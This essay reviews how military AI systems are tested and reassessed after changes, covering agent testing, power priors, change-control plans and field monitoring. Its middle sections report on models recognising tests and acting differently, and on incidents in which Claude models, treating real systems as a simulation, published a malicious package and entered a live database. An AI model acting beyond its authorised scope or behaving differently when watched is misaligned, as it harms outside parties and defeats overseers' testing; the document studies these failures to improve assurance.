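Someone still has to notice when that combination changes. The developers may never see the headquarters, and the commander may not know that a software update gave the assistant access to the live map. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) focuses on the people who work between developers and users. These integrators fit an AI system into an organisation, tell developers how people will use it and teach users what its answers mean. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a brigade needs integrators too.

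Müller and colleagues give a historical example of a sound tool that failed because of how people used it. In 1942 Japanese forces kept using the same codeword for Midway, which helped American codebreakers work out that it was the planned target. Better-trained users would have changed codewords, however strong the cipher was. Users can also reject the features that make a tool accurate. When the US military tried a planning system in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method it offered. If artillery planners did the same, they might type "best targets" and leave out the limits that testers had included in every prompt.

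Senior users can overrule integrators or end their contracts, so integrators may keep quiet about a risky new use. They may also have only a handful of users to test with, and those users change jobs. A trial with three targeting officers is weak evidence about the officers who replace them. The paper mostly recommends training, clear responsibilities and required discussions with users, but it doesn't measure whether these work. For the brigade, the simplest useful step would be to give one integrator a record of the assistant's permissions and the authority to refuse a change.

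### Testing an agent in a headquarters

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examine whether current methods are good enough to rigorously test AI used in command and control, the work of directing forces. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists.

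According to the paper, these practices rely on eight assumptions about the system under test, and agents weaken all eight. For example, testers assume they can specify the inputs, but an agent chooses which sources to consult. They assume the list of connected tools is fixed, but an agent may gain tools after certification. They also assume a result stays valid until someone declares a change to the system, but an agent that keeps notes between sessions can behave differently with the same software. In one of the paper's scenarios, an officer starting a shift inherits the agent's picture of the sea around a naval force, which includes the agent's own guesses alongside real observations. Those notes have become part of the agent's environment, but the change does not appear in any version number.

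As a remedy, the paper proposes narrower claims. Testers would vouch for the agent only in a stated role and context, such as advising or coordinating under listed assumptions. For the brigade, the claim might be that the assistant "drafts intelligence reports for an officer who has read the sources". That clearly excludes ranking targets, which a broader claim such as "supports brigade planning" would include. The paper borrows this approach from driverless cars but notes two obstacles to its military use. Military situations are harder to list than road types and speeds, and an enemy tries to create situations that nobody listed.

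Richard and colleagues set out ten claims that testers might try to support, with possible methods for each.

| Claim | Possible method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role | Sample scenarios from the stated role | The enemy can create unlisted situations |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Review each step and tool call | Slow and costly to label |
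| Software checks critical actions first | Block tool calls that break written rules | Mission goals are often too vague for rules |
| Testers can tell real change from random variation | Repeat runs from the same starting state | Good averages can hide local failures |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Replay runs and alter the agent's memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
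| Corrections reach every copy of a fact | Trace the fact through notes and summaries | Harm can occur before every copy changes |
| Results for single agents hold for the team | Test the whole team in several arrangements | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
| Testers can observe messages between agents | Corrupt messages and watch the effect | Standards for handing over tasks are still emerging |
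| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Plant known faults | Checks can pass a message that is well formed but wrong |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Monitor the team for drift | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Reviewing each step matters because small errors accumulate. If an agent takes 50 steps and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 are right only 61% of the time. In practice, an early mistake can cause later ones, or a later step can correct it, so testers have to run whole tasks many times. Using a second language model as the judge makes the testing cheaper. But in one experiment the paper cites, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

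Testing agents separately isn't enough either. In an experiment the paper describes, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, though each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. That was a deliberate attack on two models, so the figure doesn't predict how often a headquarters' agents would fail. In a more ordinary failure, the brigade's supply agent and strike agent could each produce a sound plan but assume different timetables. Nobody would find the conflict until someone put the plans together.

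The paper identifies two large gaps. No one has established how much an agent's behaviour must change before testers should revalidate it, roll it back or withdraw it. There are also no adequate criteria for judging whether a human supervisor understands the agent well enough, and has enough time, to stop it. If planners approve almost every target the assistant proposes, the assistant is in effect making the decisions. The paper suggests recording when and why operators reject a recommendation.

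They inferred the problems from published methods and the general properties of agents, without testing any agents. Many of the remedies come from recent papers and are untried in command and control. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. But a commander who relies on the public methods can currently support only narrow claims about the assistant, not the broad claim that it works as a planning tool.

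### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a tank detector, a language model can recognize signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy problem, and may answer differently. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests of AI systems from real use. The models were shown 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.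 The best model in that study did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

These scores depend partly on the choice of records. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real-use record explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the record seemed. Most of their records of real agents came from coding, so the scores may not apply to a headquarters. The researchers also asked the models directly, which shows whether models can recognise a test but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

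Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that their absence does not show that the model is unaware of being tested. A model's internal activity can reveal more, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use it to partly separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined.

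Recognition distorts a test only if it also changes behaviour. Let *b_test* be a model's rate of misbehaviour when it treats a task as a test, and *b_real* its rate when it treats the task as real. If it treats a share *q* of the test tasks and a share *u* of the real tasks as tests, and nothing else differs, then:

rate in use − rate in testing = (q − u)(b_real − b_test)

Suppose the brigade's assistant treats 80% of test tasks and 20% of real ones as tests. It ignores a limit on targets in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and 5% of the tasks it treats as real. Testers would measure a rate of 1.8%, but the rate in use would be 4.2%. The two rates would be equal if the assistant couldn't tell tests from real work, or if it behaved the same way in both.

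Many models may behave almost the same way in tests and in use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. But even a small gap could matter for mistakes that are rare and deadly, and awareness of being tested does affect behaviour in some cases. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes tests in which models' explicit reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and suppressing that reasoning could increase them.

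A test of target ranking is difficult to disguise as real work. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from work at Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes signs of a test in the environment from signs in the task itself. Testers can fix the signs in the environment by making files and tools more realistic. Signs in the task may be unavoidable, because a model could reasonably suspect a test when given a high-stakes task that people probably don't yet give to models. Telling the model that the work is real may not help. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the chance of a test at 15% to 55%.

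Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, works better. In these replays, their models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in normal use, and far less often than in traditional safety tests. But the method is hardest to use when the role is new. The brigade could replay six months of real drafting requests, but it has no real ranking requests to replay until somebody has used the assistant to rank targets.

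### Models that treated real systems as a simulation

The opposite mistake can be more dangerous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had to find hidden information on a target computer. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

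In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

The model could recognize signs of real systems. When researchers showed separate copies of it each tool result from the run in isolation, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. The context of the exercise apparently changed how the model interpreted the evidence.

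The model might have continued even if it had recognised that it was on the real internet. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the network was real. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45%, roughly as often as without the added signs. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

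Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had found a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A banner saying access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, a clear statement of what was permitted mattered much more than realism.

Such statements can also lose their effect over several turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to attack only the named systems was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The brigade should therefore enforce the assistant's permissions in the map software as well as in its prompt.

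Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures. After further investigation, the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The configuration error can't fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

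Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company then built a simulated version of that situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. These rates can't be used as forecasts, because the software running the test was set up to provoke bad behaviour, and in every harmful run the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. If a model behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real, a test will overstate the danger unless the model also mistakes real situations for fake ones, as Mythos 5 did.

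Armies have particular reason to worry that an AI system will mistake a real operation for an exercise, since headquarters often rehearse with the same software they use in operations. An assistant that has ranked imaginary targets for months might treat a real list as one more exercise. Similarly, Anthropic suggests that its own models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation because much of their training takes place in simulations. It would be safer to require the assistant to obey the same limits in exercises as in war, and to count any breach in an exercise as a failure.

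### Do general models transfer better than narrow ones?

Defenders of general-purpose models can reply that the models' breadth is an advantage. A detector trained on desert pictures cannot use a report that the enemy now covers its tanks with tyres. A language model has been trained on text about many places and kinds of equipment, and an officer can add the report to its prompt in a sentence. Large pretrained image models also tend to lose less accuracy in new conditions than older models, though they still lose some.

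The ChatGPT study gives this reply limited support. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, forecasts from old conversations correlated strongly with later rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Where the researchers could compare the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, and a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time and the tests 54%. But such a correlation can be high even when some forecasts are badly wrong, as the 21-fold error shows. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change was more accurate than the forecasts on nine of 20 behaviours. The study also covered only one product and excluded business customers and coding agents. It shows that behaviour in one role can be fairly predictable, but not that good behaviour in one role carries over to another.

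To support the claim for target ranking, the brigade would need to test the assistant in that role. It could run the assistant on live information while its officers drew up their own list, with nobody acting on the assistant's list. Officers who hadn't seen either list would then judge a random sample of entries from both. This is close to a direct test in Parker's sense, and because the documents are real, the assistant has fewer clues that it is in a trial. Repeating the trial in a second area would show how much performance falls after a move.

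A narrower ranking program should go through the same trials. Suppose its share of seriously wrong targets rises from 3% in the first area to 9% in the second, while the assistant's rises from 10% to 12%. The assistant transfers better, since its error rate rises by two points instead of six, but the narrow program is the safer choice in both areas. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 9% and 12%, the officers would need to judge about 1,600 independent targets from each system. At ten targets a day, that would take more than five months, though larger differences would show up much sooner.

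Even a good result would leave part of the new role untested. Nobody relies on the list during such a trial, so the trial can't show whether tired planners would catch a wrong target at midnight. The assistant also lacks permission to add entries to the gunners' list, which is one of the things the commander wants to change. The brigade could test the planners separately by putting known mistakes into lists during an exercise and counting how many they catch.

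## How much must be assessed again after a change?

Five months of trials may be reasonable before an assistant starts ranking targets, but no army can spend that long on every change. An approval would mean very little if it covered the system despite any difference, but the army could field nothing if every difference voided it. Frequent software updates make the problem worse. If a full assessment of the armed drone took two months and the contractor retrained the detector every month, crews would be flying a later, unassessed version by the time testers finished.

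In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) asked 128 people who work with AI to rate 43 proposed requirements for checking whether a system still works when conditions change. About 84% agreed that auditors should reassess a system continuously or after a triggering event, and 8% disagreed. This agreement doesn't establish how large a change must be to require reassessment. In written comments, one respondent cautioned against reassessment after every minor change and another against overburdening low-risk systems. The researchers concluded that a reassessment should follow changes that can "materially affect" a claim about the system. The survey measured opinions, not the results of reassessment, and four in ten respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness.

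An army has several options between assessing everything again and assessing nothing. It can repeat only the tests that a change affects, count old results as partial evidence, approve limited use for a limited time, or approve a range of changes in advance.

### Which claims does a change affect?

An approval rests on many separate claims, and most changes affect only some of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Pentagon developers record these claims with the evidence for each. The main claim covers a system only "while operating within its defined scope". Under the framework, developers must reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when somebody identifies an unanticipated risk. The framework leaves each programme to decide which changes are major and how to trace a change to the claims it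 affects.

For the armed drone, the tracing might look like this:

| Claim | Same drone moves to woodland | Detector retrained on woodland | New battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds 90% of armoured vehicles | Retest | Retest | Still holds |
| It rarely attacks civilian vehicles | Retest | Retest | Still holds |
| It returns safely if it loses its radio link | Retest, because trees and hills block signals | Still holds | Check its range |
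| Its crew can call off an attack in time | Retest, because the crew sees less | Still holds if the display is the same | Still holds |
| Its warhead detonates only on impact with the target | Check whether branches set it off | Still holds | Still holds |

The move to woodland affects all five claims without altering any part of the drone, while retraining the detector affects two.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, offers a more detailed method. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, such as the model, its tools or its data, and a rating of how much it depends on each. After a change, the assessor looks up the effect in a table:

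| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only at the margins | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but it cannot support any new use. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. Under these rules, the drone's crews could keep flying over desert while testers investigated a minor update, but a commander could not start flights over woods during that time.

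Srivastava's list of components does not include terrain, although each record states the test conditions. An army would have to add "bare desert" to the list for the drone's accuracy results and rate the results' dependence on it as critical. Moving the drone to woodland would then count as a major change and invalidate those results for the new region, even if the software was identical.

The method can trace only the dependencies that somebody has declared. Ariane 5's engineers would not have found their fault this way unless they had recorded that the navigation unit depended on the rocket's flight path. Srivastava's partial solution is to retest any evidence with no declared dependencies after any change larger than a patch, which gives developers a reason to declare them. Each organisation must also set its own limit on how many small changes can accumulate.

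### What are 300 old trials worth in a new place?

Once testers know which claims need new evidence, they have to decide whether the old evidence still counts for anything. Suppose they ran 300 independent desert trials in which the armed drone could have attacked a civilian vehicle, and it never did. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that result would be:

P(no failures in 300 trials) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

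At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is just under 5%. The trials therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below about 1%, but only for conditions like those in the desert.

Counting the 300 trials in full for woodland would assume that the move makes no difference, while ignoring them would assume that the desert taught the army nothing about the drone. Statisticians have a method for positions in between, called the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen set out in 2000. It is used mainly in medicine, where researchers may want to combine a new trial with an older one on similar patients. The method raises the likelihood of the old data to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

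prior for p ∝ (likelihood of the old data given p)ᵃ × initial prior for p

If each trial fails with probability p, the likelihood of 300 trials with no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Giving the desert trials one-fifth weight means raising this to the power of one fifth, which gives (1 − p)⁶⁰, the likelihood of 60 trials with no failures. The desert trials therefore count as 60 woodland trials, and another 240 woodland trials without a failure would restore the original claim.

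| Weight given to the desert trials | Woodland trials they are worth | New trials needed, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate from the new trials alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| One tenth | 30 | 270 | 1.1% |
| One fifth | 60 | 240 | 1.2% |
| One half | 150 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | None |

The last column shows what the army would know if the desert trials turned out to be irrelevant. At one-fifth weight, counting them would do little harm, because the 240 new trials alone put the failure rate below 1.2%, but the army would save only 60 trials. At half weight it would save 150 trials, but the drone could be attacking civilian vehicles at twice the rate the army claims.

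A fixed weight becomes dangerous when there is a lot of old data. If the army had run 1,500 desert trials and each counted as one fifth of a woodland trial, they would be worth 300 woodland trials. The army could then claim a woodland failure rate below 1% without flying any trials in woodland. Testers should therefore cap the total credit as well as choosing a weight. With a cap of 60 trials, the army would still need 240 new woodland trials, however many it had run in the desert.

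If one woodland trial failed, the army would need about 410 woodland trials instead of 240 to support the same claim. The failure would also be a reason to doubt the weight, since the drone never failed in the desert. More elaborate versions of the method use the new data to help set the weight, but they can't help an army plan the number of trials before it has any woodland data.

### Who could justify the weight?

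The army can't work out the weight from the desert trials, because none of them took place in woodland. The best evidence would come from earlier moves. Records of ten similar detectors tested in both desert and woodland, for example, would show how often detectors that did well in the desert also did well in woodland. If woodland failure rates were usually close to desert ones, a weight of one half might be defensible. If some were ten times as high, even one fifth would be too high. Few armies are likely to have such records, so the weight would often be an expert's guess.

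The contractor wants to sell the drone and the commander wants to fly it, so neither should choose the weight alone. An independent test office is a better choice, provided it consults the developers about the training data and the commander's staff about the region. Srivastava's rules for claims with serious consequences support this, since they do not allow the team that builds or runs a system to be the only source of evidence. The rules also require an organisation to set its acceptable failure rate before a test. The weight should be set before the test too, because somebody who has seen the results could pick whichever weight makes the results sufficient.

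One weight for the whole trial is often too crude. The army may learn more about woodland from results in desert scrub than from results on bare sand, and tests of the fuse may apply almost completely. If the testers cannot justify a weight, they should use zero for the claims that could kill civilians if wrong. For this drone, a weight of zero requires 60 more trials than a weight of one fifth, which is a modest amount of extra work to avoid having to defend a guess.

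### Approving limited use for a limited time

An army that needs to use the drone in the woods before the trials are finished can approve a narrower use. Srivastava's rules require a restricted approval to state its scope, duration and maximum exposure, and the people it may affect. If evidence about a serious harm is missing, reducing the amount of use is not enough, and the approval must also name a tested safeguard outside the model that stops the harm from reaching anyone.

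If the drone's failure rate over woodland were 1%, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 10% over ten attacks and 63% over 100. Limiting the drone to ten attacks therefore makes a mistake less likely, but each attack is as dangerous as before. Requiring an operator to approve every target could prevent mistaken attacks, if tests show that operators reject the wrong targets at the pace they will face in use.

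Approvals can also expire. Srivastava proposes giving each one an end date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it sooner, along with the monitoring needed to detect them. For the drone, the list might include the first confirmed use of decoys, any retraining of the detector, a flight outside the mapped region, and a decision to stop checking targets before an attack. Writing the list makes the assessors record their assumptions while they still remember them.

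End dates help with changes that nobody notices. The right period depends on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. Results for a fuse might last for years, while results for a detector might last only until the enemy next changes its camouflage. Under Srivastava's rules, an approval cannot outlast any dated evidence it depends on. A very short period could leave crews without a drone in the middle of an operation, and commanders would then press for extensions. The rules permit exceptions, but each needs a reason, a named approver and its own end date.

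No organisation has yet shown that these rules lead to better decisions. Srivastava demonstrates them on an invented customer-refund agent and says that none of the new elements has been validated in practice. Still, stating what would end an approval takes very little effort and gives a later commander something definite to check.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical regulators let manufacturers obtain approval for future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how this works in the United States for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it approves them, the manufacturer can make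 the planned changes without a new application for each one.

The plan does not cover every change a manufacturer might want to make. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new submission. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of changes in the plan. This is good advice because five changes that can be made in any combination produce 32 possible versions of a device, and ten produce 1,024. Testing each change alone would not show how they work together.

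Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial, so they do not require a new assessment.

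The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so for weapons it can serve only as a model. It is a better model for systems that are retrained than for those moved to a new environment. Its definition of intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies, so a drone sold for desert use would have a different intended purpose over woodland. But a substantial modification is a change to the system itself, so the term, like the American rule on "modified versions", may not cover an unaltered drone.

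An army could fix this by writing new environments into the plan. The approval for a desert drone might allow its use in open woodland once testers have labelled 400 random local images, the detector has met a stated accuracy on them, and the drone has completed 240 flights with its weapons disabled and no mistaken attack. Dense forest and inhabited areas would remain outside the plan and need a full assessment. The commander would know in advance what the move required, and the reviewers would have set the standard before anyone was waiting for the drone. The plan could also list the changes that local lawyers may approve.

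A developer could still defeat a plan by submitting retrained versions until one passes. Suppose the plan requires 100 trials without a failure, and every version fails 2% of the time. Each version then has about a 13% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 76%. Requiring 300 trials without a failure would lower the chance for ten versions to about 2%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more trials after each failed attempt, and the developer should have to report the versions that did not pass.

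### Faults that were there from the start

Every option so far begins with a change that somebody has planned or noticed, but Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, argues that many dangerous faults do not arise from a change at all. In one of his two invented cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern on their traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing, but not from that angle. In the other, a language model helps officers to assess targets. Officers under pressure write their requests in an urgent tone, the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy, and many of the approved targets turn out to be civilian.

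In both cases the fault was present when the army approved the system, and only the army's knowledge changed. A rule requiring reassessment after a modification would not apply. The urgent prompts could count as a change in the operating environment, since testers had presumably been calmer, but nobody had reason to think tone mattered.

Kwik proposes iterative assessment, in which reviewers treat every approval as provisional and revise it as evidence arrives from use. Reviewers collect that evidence themselves instead of waiting for complaints. Units in the field track harm to civilians, share reports with one another and with headquarters, and restrict a system as soon as they have reason to doubt it.

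Sharing reports matters because a single unit may see too few mistakes to recognise a pattern. Suppose testers expected one attack in 200 to be mistaken, but ten platoons each make one mistake in 40 attacks. If the testers were right, each platoon would have an 18% chance of at least one mistake, so its commander could reasonably call it bad luck. The chance of ten or more mistakes in all 400 attacks would be less than one in 20,000, so an officer who saw all ten reports would know that the approved failure rate was wrong.

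Kwik also considers what a commander should do before anyone knows the cause. In the drone case, a platoon commander could stop using the drones, use them only where there are no local civilians, or use them there only for defence. It would be unreasonable to keep using them after checking only that nobody nearby wore distinctive clothing, because the reports do not yet show that clothing is the cause. The restriction should cover the broadest plausible explanation until an investigation narrows it. Kwik would withdraw the language model even after engineers found the cause, since a model that reacts to urgency might also react to anger or desperation.

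He presents this as good practice, not an existing legal duty, and accepts that tracking civilian harm after every attack takes people and equipment from other work. He also concedes that the approach cannot prevent the first accidents. He wants units in the field to be able to act before a formal review, because a review would probably have taken longer than the month in which the drones in his hypothetical example kept killing people.

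### How quickly should soldiers update a weapon?

Some officers think the greater danger is that armies will adapt too slowly. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues call for a system that can produce, check and deliver updates within 24 to 72 hours. They describe how Russian forces in 2022 adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer engineers to retrain the software on new pictures, and the drones could find Russian positions again within days. If the army had waited two months for a full assessment, its drones would have been nearly useless in the meantime.

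West and colleagues warn that when soldiers improvise updates to weapons, the updates can bypass quality checks and leave units with incompatible versions. They propose a specialist unit for updates, local test facilities, and "pre-approved adaptation boundaries" that limit the types of model, inputs and mission settings engineers may use. Their proposal is much like a predetermined change control plan, but with less time for testing.

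Their precedent is electronic warfare, where specialists already update aircraft with new information about enemy radars. The comparison is better evidence that updates can be delivered quickly than that they are safe. Adding one radar to a library should not change the other entries, whereas retraining a detector can change its output for any image. For a weapon, the boundaries therefore need to limit both what engineers may alter and what the new version does, such as how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target.

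Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, also expects updates within hours or days. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggests training people in combat units to test AI, because sending every update to a central facility would take too long in wartime. But he says rushing systems into the field out of fear of losing to China is risky, because an army would then discover on the battlefield that they don't work as intended.

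The strongest reason for caution is that armies learn about some mistakes faster than others. The Australian article's examples are all of systems that missed an enemy or lost a radio link, and soldiers notice such failures quickly. They may never hear about a mistaken strike behind enemy lines. If engineers retrain the detector every few days on the failures reported to them, they will mostly be teaching it to find more tanks. Each update could make it more likely to attack doubtful shapes, and there would not be a comparable number of reports of mistaken strikes to correct this.

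Waiting for those reports would also mean learning about faults from civilian deaths. Suppose an update makes the armed drone attack a civilian vehicle in one of every 100 attacks. The army hears about half of these mistakes, and its officers recognise a pattern after three reports. On average, they would need 600 attacks to recognise it, six of them on civilian vehicles. If the army instead flew 300 comparable trials with the weapons disabled, it would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, without hurting anyone. At 100 flights a day, the trials would fit into the 72 hours that West and colleagues allow, although three days might not include much variety in weather or traffic.

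Testing is less likely to find very rare faults. If the drone attacked a civilian vehicle once in 10,000 attacks, 300 trials would have only a 3% chance of revealing the fault. Evidence from use may be the only practical way to find such a fault, so Kwik's approach is most useful here. It does not justify leaving soldiers and civilians to discover a fault that three days of test flights would probably have exposed.

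An army can also learn from mistakes that never become attacks. If an operator has to approve every target during the first weeks over woodland, each tractor the operator rejects gives the engineers a labelled example and shows the testers how the drone behaves there. Kwik recommends that military AI record all its inputs and outputs, like the black box on an airliner, which would preserve these near misses. But the record would not identify the tractors that the operator approved by mistake, so somebody else would have to check a random sample of the approved targets.
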